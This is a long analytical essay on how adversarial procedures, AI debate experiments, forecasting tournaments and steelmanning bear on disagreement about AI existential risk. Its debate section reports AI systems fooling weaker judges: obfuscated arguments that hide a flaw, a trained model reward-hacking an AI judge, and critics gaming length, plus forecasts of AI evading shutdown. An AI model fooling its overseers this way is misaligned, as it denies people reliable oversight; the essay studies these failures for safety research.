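A party with only suggestive evidence can still make a case, because a longer search will usually find something that looks good. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who relies on the most favourable evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages all the evidence, and finds that neither method is always better.

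Suppose a court has to value the damage to a house, and honest experts' valuations are spread evenly from $50,000 below the true figure to $50,000 above it. The plaintiff consults nine experts and presents the highest valuation, while the defendant presents the lowest he can find. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of three ways to decide.

| Experts consulted by plaintiff and defendant | Judge splits the difference | Judge knows both numbers and corrects for them | Investigator averages the same total number of experts |
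|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | $6,400 | $6,400 | $6,800 |
| 9 and 4 | $10,600 | $7,900 | $8,000 |
| 9 and 1 | $25,100 | $8,600 | $9,100 |

With equal budgets, the two exaggerations cancel out, and the advocates do slightly better than the investigator. As the defendant's budget falls, the advocates lose this advantage and then do worse than the investigator. With only one expert, the defendant has nothing to choose from, so the judge's figure is $20,000 too high on average.

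Most of that loss comes from the judge not knowing the budgets. If she knows that the plaintiff consulted nine experts, she can subtract the $40,000 that this selection adds on average and give the corrected figure most of the weight. Her error then rises only from $6,400 to $8,600. Telling a judge how hard each side searched may therefore help nearly as much as paying for the weaker side to search more.

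The small advantage in the first row depends on valuations being evenly spread. If they followed a bell curve, the investigator's error would be little more than half the advocates' error, even with equal budgets.

Advocates may also exaggerate their evidence. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, assumed that both parties know the truth and that greater exaggeration costs them more. A judge who understands these costs can infer the true figure from an inflated claim. But when the truth is close to what she already expected, neither party finds it worthwhile to testify, and she misses the small difference between the truth and her expectation. Either the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure can be better, depending on how much accuracy is worth compared with the cost of testimony.

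### Debates between AI models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks one. The three researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. They normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

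Much of the early evidence comes from a reading test in which only the advocates can see the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human judges with both human and AI advocates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI advocates with both human and AI judges. Judges chose between two answers, so they would be right about 50% of the time by guessing.

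| Study | Advocates | Judges | Judge alone | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Human | Human | | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | Human | | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The AI advocates in the 2023 study were poor at arguing for wrong answers, which helps explain why a single AI advocate did little harm. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

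Khan and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection by having each advocate write up to 16 versions of an argument and a model pick the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate when both debaters became more persuasive this way, because the debater with the correct answer gained more. But when a lone consultant became more persuasive, judges became less accurate. These results roughly match the bell-curve model, in which equal searching leaves the true side ahead and one-sided searching misleads a listener who does not correct for it.

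Judges may benefit mainly from seeing both cases, and less from the advocates' rebuttals. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work. The gap may be small only because the models were bad at rebuttal. But if the result holds for people, a reader can get much of the benefit of a debate from two good essays written separately.

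### Is debate better than no help at all?

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges were four AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks.

Debate compared less favourably with a judge who answers alone. It helped most judges when the advocates could read an article that the judge could not, though giving judges the article worked better than any form of advocacy. When everyone had the same information, debate made little or no difference for the two judges of middling ability. On such text questions, it lowered the accuracy of the weakest judge and of the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters.

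Consultancy is also easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When they counted only the cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, it was right on 84% of the text questions without an article, so a judge who always believed it would have matched that score. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing when the model was wrong, but also made them doubt it more often when it was right. How much an opponent helps therefore depends on how often the lone advocate would have been wrong.

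Two papers from 2025 again favoured debate over consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found an advantage of up to 19 percentage points on disputed factual claims, and *Debating for Better Reasoning* found an advantage on questions that combine images and text.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic agree or disagree with another model's solution to a programming or logic problem. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges that only noted the critic's disagreement did not improve. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are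 too few to establish a general rule.

The largest recent study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging than its title suggests. Participants answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Accuracy was about 50% after participants heard from a single consultant instead. But the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise would have occurred even if the debate had only made them guess. With about 90 people, the group was also too small to show that 58% is better than guessing. The result was stronger when small groups voted and confident members' votes counted for more, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65%.

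AI judges in the same study mostly knew the answers already. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and three small open models also did worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds.

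### A flaw can cost more to find than to make

A debate can be unequal even when both sides have equal budgets. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a problem called obfuscated arguments, in which a debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but nobody else knows which, and the debater may not know either. An honest opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent could also say about a sound argument.

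Suppose a debater can write ten steps of an argument in an hour, but checking one step takes an hour. In 100 hours he writes a 1,000-step argument with one flaw. An opponent with the same 100 hours can check a tenth of the steps, so she has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. She would need 500 hours for an even chance. The judge cannot solve this by rejecting every long argument, because some true claims need long arguments.

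The critic can have the advantage instead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. In early runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic unable to explain a real mistake.

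With that limit, debate did help. A model trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

Both imbalances can arise in the dispute over AI. A skeptic may need months to find the weakest step in a book-length case for catastrophe or in a developer's long safety case. But anyone can dismiss either case in a sentence that takes its defenders pages to answer. Giving each side the same number of researchers or the same speaking time does not correct for either imbalance.

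Theorists have proposed debate rules that might correct for unequal advocates. Elasky and colleagues mention one design in which a dishonest debater gains nothing from having vastly more computing power than an honest one. In another, called prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives a probability for each step instead of having to find the faulty one. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), having opponents cooperate to narrow their dispute to points a judge can check helped weak judges more than debate did.

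### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers because the researchers needed them to score the judges. Nobody can yet score a judge's estimate of AI existential risk. If a debate moves an audience's estimate from 10% to 20%, we can't tell from the change whether their judgement improved.

The experiments also gave judges two answers, one of which was correct. In a debate about AI risk, neither advocate may be right. They might defend 1% and 50% when the best estimate is 10%, or even 80%. A judge who settles on a number between theirs lets whoever chose the advocates set the range.

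The reading experiments depended on evidence that the judge could trust. Software marked each quotation that really appeared in the story, and Khan and colleagues warn that without it a debater could invent a different story. The experiments give some reason to expect that two informed advocates will help a judge more than one would on the parts of the AI dispute she can check, such as the wording of a bill, but much less reason to expect this for forecasts.

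We also do not know whether being right makes an advocate more persuasive in arguments about the distant future. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the same model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer. If this does not hold for AI risk, a debate between equal advocates will be fair, but its result will not help a judge tell which side is right. Elasky and colleagues likewise leave open whether their findings extend to fields where a computer cannot check the answer.

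Researchers could test part of this by asking judges to predict outcomes that will be known within a year, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test. They could then compare the accuracy of judges who hear two advocates, one, or none. If the judges who hear two predict best, that would support using debates for short-term questions about AI, but judges could still be wrong about a catastrophe with no close precedent.

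## What happens when opponents on AI risk work together?

Advocates in a debate try to win over a judge, so neither gains by admitting a doubt. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study under rules they accept in advance. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method from about 2001, because he thought the usual exchange of critiques and replies in journals made scientists angry and rarely changed their minds. Under his rules, the rivals design a test together and write down what each expects it to show. A neutral arbiter oversees the work, and the rivals publish the result jointly, whichever side it supports.

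Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and his colleague Cory Clark later developed adversarial collaboration at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), each side must first show that it can describe the other's view fairly. Both sides then agree which data would move them towards the other's view. These rules leave little room for either side to run many tests and publish only the most favourable result (best-of-n selection), because both have agreed on one test and must publish whatever it shows.

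Kahneman used the method on one of his own findings. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' everyday happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had collected mood ratings from people's phones, reported that it kept rising beyond that point. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published a joint paper in 2023. They found a plateau only among the least happy fifth of people, beginning at around $100,000. Kahneman's questions had mostly measured degrees of unhappiness, and Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he averaged the unhappy minority together with everyone else.

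Such partial resolutions seem to be common. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Finding a good test can also be hard. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which came out of a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, explains that rivals need a question on which every theory makes a prediction, and they may settle for one that is peripheral to the theories' main claims.

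### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The first large attempt to bring opponents on AI risk together was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included specialists in threats to humanity and superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants explained their forecasts to one another and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

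In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that policy debates rest on forecasts people seldom state, and that the tournament was meant to make them explicit. He added that both groups might be wrong.

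The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that had since occurred.

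The experts forecast the Olympiad result more accurately, but this is weak evidence that they are also right about extinction. The two groups had often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about the end of the century, so events that surprised both do little to show which group is right about the long term. The forecasting error matters more for people who gave a low estimate mainly because they thought dangerous AI would take too long to arrive.

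### Eight weeks in 2023

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study of AI alone to find out why the two groups disagreed so strongly. Rosenberg and colleagues' report is the fullest account, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The study is also relevant to Scott Alexander's objection to the tournament, which he raised that July. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing AI alongside a dozen other topics was too little.

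The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. To recruit them, it started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder (now called Coefficient Giving), and then searched more widely.

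The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-to-one call with an opponent. On these calls, the pair tried to summarise each other's views and find cruxes. Moderators attended about 35 of the calls and stepped in when forum threads turned combative.

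The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The discussions accounted for little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave policy developments as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, though their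 median rose.

The strict definition of a catastrophe explains only some of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median estimate rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

### How much is a crux worth?

Participants and moderators came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer forecasts. Nearly all of these questions will have an answer by 2030. The institute then calculated how useful each answer would be.

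The first measure, value of information, is how much a person expects an answer to change her own estimate. In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her current estimate has to equal the average of her two possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is:

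20% = 35% × 28% + 65% × 15.7%

So if AI does not show this ability, her estimate should drop to 15.7%. The institute asked participants for the other three figures and calculated this one from them. It measured changes on a logarithmic scale, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%.

The same rule limits how far a sceptic can expect her estimate to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%. A very low estimate therefore partly explains why a sceptic's cruxes are weak, and weak cruxes alone do not show that she is stubborn.

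The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. The best near-term crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The report works through the calculation for one sceptic and one concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

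| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| METR does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The institute combined these by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, 1 point less than before.

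Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Their percentage comes from the logarithmic measure of how much each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. Applying that percentage to a gap in percentage points makes the reduction look slightly larger than a simple average does. Either way, the best crux should close about 5% of the gap.

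METR's evaluation would narrow the disagreement mainly by reassuring the concerned. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, both sides become more worried and the gap between them grows. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave this finding only a 1% chance. The criteria could also distort the result. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that one criterion is much harder to meet than the rest for models that need specialised hardware, so METR could answer "no" in 2030 about models that are dangerous in other ways.

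Several popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median participant on each side would not change her estimate if US growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI models before release. AI solving novel mathematics problems would have made little difference, moving the median concerned estimate down to 20% and leaving the median sceptic's at about 0.1%. AI systems have since solved famous open problems, but going by these answers, neither side should have changed its mind much about extinction.

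For both groups, the most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. If the median superforecaster's estimate rose to 5% or more, the median sceptic's would rise to 1%. Participants would probably be responding to the new evidence that such a change suggests, rather than simply copying peers whose reasoning they trust. Still, an answer that persuades one group may not change the other's view.

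### The next thousand years

The groups gave much closer answers when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When at least one of these harms occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
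| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Each row is a separate median, so the first three need not add up to the fourth. The concerned group also put the probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

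Much of the dispute is about speed. The sceptics expected physical tasks to hold AI back, companies to adopt it slowly, and societies to notice danger in time to respond. Some of them considered a 1% risk high and saw no reason why it should lead to different policies than a 25% risk. The agreement over a thousand years is still less impressive than it looks, because a long period of misery is very different from extinction, and nobody has shown that people can forecast even one century ahead.

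The participants also disagreed about how to reason about events without precedent. One concerned participant observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five items, each with a 50% chance, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in podcast transcripts. Here the participants could examine each other's reasoning directly, but their views still did not converge.

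### Does an effort gap explain the disagreement?

The study makes it hard to attribute the disagreement to ignorance of the other side's arguments. In a final survey, participants on each side listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what that side's members had written themselves. Some participants still complained that opponents misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without understanding it deeply.

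Trammell's account of why well-informed people agree could be tested with paid readers, and the sceptics come close to being such a group. After a median of 80 hours, they still put the risk at about one in a thousand. This suggests that people who have chosen to study AI risk for years agree partly because those who weren't convinced tended to leave. But the institute picked these sceptics because they had kept low estimates through the tournament, so a random group of paid readers might have moved much further.

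The two groups had equal numbers of participants, but the effort behind their cases was unequal. The concerned group drew on arguments that a community had spent years refining. The sceptics worked longer during the study, but they spent some of that time learning the other side's case. The institute asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with other material that its staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group received no comparable introduction to the sceptical case, perhaps because nobody had written an equally developed version of it.

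If sceptics had taken this better-prepared case at face value, their estimates should have risen. The estimates barely changed, so the extra effort did little to persuade them. The sceptics may have corrected for that effort, or they may have given little weight to any long theoretical argument, whoever made it. The study's results fit either explanation, and they don't show how far the concerned would have moved if sceptics had spent years preparing their own case.

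Unequal effort would also need to have a very large effect to explain the whole disagreement. At the start, the concerned group's median odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the sceptics'. In the bell-curve model described earlier, making 100 attempts at an argument instead of 10 multiplies the odds by about 2.6 for a reader who does not correct for the extra effort. To reach a factor of 333, the concerned group would have needed that advantage on about six independent arguments, with no correction on any of them. A smaller distortion is plausible, but most of the gap probably has other causes, such as the different starting points and methods of reasoning that participants described.

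The study's recruitment limits what it can show about either camp as a whole. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly and communicated well, and the funder helped choose the concerned side, which was a sensible way to get able advocates for that view. But 22 hand-picked people can't show how opinion is distributed among experts, and the sample was too small to rank most of the cruxes reliably.

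### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read essays from April 2025 added a new pair of opponents to the dispute. *AI 2027*, whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, describes AI systems that automate AI research and quickly become superhuman. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025 some of these authors spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

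They published a joint statement that November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had brought them together, wrote the first draft. Its eleven points of agreement include the following:

- Training AI systems to behave as people intend is an unsolved problem, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- Current systems should not have autonomous control over critical infrastructure, weapons or government decisions.
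- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check their systems regularly.
- Rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

Agreement between opponents is useful to an observer who worries about selection, because a one-sided search is a poor explanation for a recommendation that both camps endorse. But the statement is also selective, because its authors set out to list what they shared. They say that they still disagree "wildly" about the long term. Some of the agreement also comes from definitions. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and more cheaply, so accepting that such a system would not be a normal technology concedes little.

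Opponents can also share a mistake, as the tournament's forecasts of AI progress showed. The joint statement predicted that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics. But its claim that AI could reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 has held up well so far.

The statement does not resolve the main disagreement, which is about what happens once AI can do AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will then accelerate sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will still depend on slow feedback from the real world. In a guide on their AI as Normal Technology site, they explain why a middle ground is hard to find and why one worldview is hard to understand from inside the other. In the joint statement, both sides promised further work on measurements that could distinguish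 the two futures early.

Kapoor and Narayanan's side has since produced some of that evidence. They help lead CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged both of its papers to be clear rejections. It settled on weak experiments early and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of starting again. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

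The study borrows several features of adversarial collaboration. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, and some were too pessimistic. Nine of eleven survey respondents expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix, which did not happen. Seven expected it to cherry-pick results, but the agents mostly abandoned their more marketable claims. Kirgis and colleagues also state that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and that this could have affected the design. They report that coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just settled on an early idea.

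But nobody who wrote *AI 2027* took part, so nobody on that side had agreed beforehand that two rejected papers would count against a rapid acceleration. They could reasonably answer that two papers is a small sample, that newer models have since appeared, or that AI could greatly speed up research without doing this kind of work alone. Kirgis and colleagues accept the last point. A joint version of the experiment could settle such objections in advance. The two camps might choose twenty unpublished papers and agree on the models and budgets. Each camp would then write down how many acceptances, by what date, would make it change its forecast.

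## Can the neglected side's best case be built on purpose?

Opponents who work together can test only arguments somebody has already made. If few people have worked on one side of a question, that side's best arguments may not have been made yet.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne thinks these missing arguments should make us less confident now. Many people who would have made good philosophers took other jobs, and some philosophers died young. In *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014), he argues that thinking about such people can lead us to give up philosophical beliefs. If they had examined our best arguments, they would very likely have raised objections that we could not answer, and it is partly luck that we haven't heard them.

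One reply is that history also deprived us of people who would have answered those objections, so the two groups cancel out. Fantl (2020), reviewing Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits*, explains Ballantyne's answer that if we don't know which group would have won, we should be uncertain rather than remain as confident as before.

Fantl's own objection is that strong total evidence can outweigh counterarguments nobody has answered, including imaginary ones. Similarly, someone who sees a trick proof that 2 = 1 can be sure it contains a mistake without finding the mistake, because everything else she knows counts against the conclusion. In a second review, *The Epistemologist's Moment*, Fantl adds that a rule of lowering one's confidence whenever there might be unexamined evidence on the other side would help anyone who wants to manufacture doubt.

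Pigliucci (2012), in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, questions whether arguments nobody has made should concern us, since we can't consult philosophers who don't exist and have to rely on the objections real people raise. He allows that such arguments matter more in philosophy than in physics, where there is so much data that few theories fit it. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are closer to philosophy in this respect.

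The cancelling reply works best when people have searched equally hard for arguments on both sides. If there is an effort gap, the neglected side should have more easily found arguments that no one has made yet. A reader who has already corrected for the gap should not lower her estimate again, but she can still learn a lot if someone makes the missing arguments.

In the earlier example, supporters of a claim made 100 attempts with a best of 2.5, opponents made 10 with a best of 2.0, and a reader who corrected for the unequal effort ended at 25%. Suppose someone pays the opponents to make another 90 attempts. There is about a 15% chance that they find nothing better than 2.0. If so, the reader should raise her estimate to 99%. If they do find something better, her estimate should fall to about 13% on average. Real attempts overlap, so the actual changes would be smaller. Even the well-argued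 side has a reason to want this search, because a failed search would strengthen its case.

A steelman is the strongest version of a position one does not hold. A steelmanning audit checks whether someone has built the less-argued side's strongest case, and whether people on that side accept it as theirs. No standard protocol for such an audit seems to exist, but researchers and funders have tried several of the parts it would need.

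### Passing as an opponent

In an ideological Turing test, a person tries to pass as someone who holds the opposing view. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes the original proposal by the economist Bryan Caplan, a libertarian. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal.

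Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a simpler version. The researchers asked 902 American partisans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. A random half had to pretend to belong to the other party. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and could earn a bonus for telling the real ones from the fakes. These readers did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own party. Strong partisans were as good at faking as moderates.

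For *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025), Brand, Brady and Stafford asked 600 people in Britain to give reasons for and against Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination or veganism. A reason for a view, written by an opponent of it, passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with their own side's reasons. Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test* reports pass rates of 54% to 71%. These are high, since even a genuine reason would pass only about half the time.

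Other studies found more misunderstanding. Experimental History mentions work by Mike Yeomans in which people were poor at pretending to support or oppose President Obama's health care law. Econlib describes a 1972 study of students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War. Each group rejected more of the statements its opponents had written for its side than of those its own members had written.

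Passing the test is also easier than writing a steelman. Brand and colleagues asked only for reasons an opponent "might give", which need not be good, and a perfect imitation of the average opponent contains nothing new. They quote a harder standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted the other side to respond, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". The test is still useful in an audit because it can catch a writer who has replaced the opposing view with one that is easier to refute.

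There seem to be no published pass rates for AI existential risk. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which each side listed the other's best arguments and the lists largely matched what the other side had written.

### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

Organisations that want to hear the other side often appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever he believes. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better even when the others knew that the person playing the role actually held the view. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

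Nemeth's team measured how dissent affected listeners' thinking, so the results do not show that sincere dissenters write stronger cases. The difference between sincere and assigned dissenters can also fade, since the tournament debaters described earlier began to believe their assigned side within fifteen minutes. Even so, a funder that wants its staff to think harder about scepticism should probably hire some sceptics before it asks a believer to argue the sceptical side.

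### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders of AI safety work have offered prizes for arguments that they were wrong. The Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced its contest in September 2022. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller one the next year. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) sets out its terms. Both contests asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely people are to lose control of it, with catastrophic results, if someone develops it by 2070. AGI here means roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people can.

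| | Future Fund, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | $15,000 to $1.5 million each | Six, worth $225,000 in total |
| Starting estimate of catastrophe | 15% | 5% to 50%, depending on the judge |
| What earned the main prizes | Moving an estimate past a set threshold | Changing judges' beliefs (67%) and clarifying concepts (33%) |
| Judges | The fund, with superforecasters as a check | The funder's own staff |
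| Result | FTX went bankrupt | 135 entries, six winners |

The Future Fund announced that an essay that moved its 15% estimate to 7% or 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. A commenter pointed out that these thresholds rewarded one-sidedness. An entrant who knew of evidence in both directions would do best to leave out the evidence on one side, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer. The commenter suggested paying in proportion to how much each essay changed the estimate.

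Another commenter doubted that the contest would reach experts who found the subject silly, because these experts would expect the fund to be hard to persuade and would not know which of its many assumptions to attack first. After FTX collapsed, Nick Beckstead, who had announced the contest, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. The contest still attracted some serious work. AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by Katja Grace, who also led the survey of AI authors described earlier.

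In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft lists two first prizes of $50,000. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for disputing an argument, based on human evolution, that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable without their good behaviour keeping up. David Wheaton, who won a second-place prize, estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems will by default only pretend to share their developers' goals.

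The essays seem to have had little effect on the judges. Schukraft, who helped run the contest, wrote in a comment that they had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the funder, because the funder had asked for challenges to its own views. The funder published no estimates from before and after the judges read the essays, and did not say which arguments had persuaded anyone. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the sceptical arguments were weak or the judges were hard to persuade.

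The philosopher David Thorstad had asked for outside judges before the contest closed, because groups that share a worldview tend to reinforce it. Schukraft replied that the contest was meant to change the funder's own thinking, which an outsider could not represent. He accepted that the judges might miss an excellent point if it came in an unfamiliar style.

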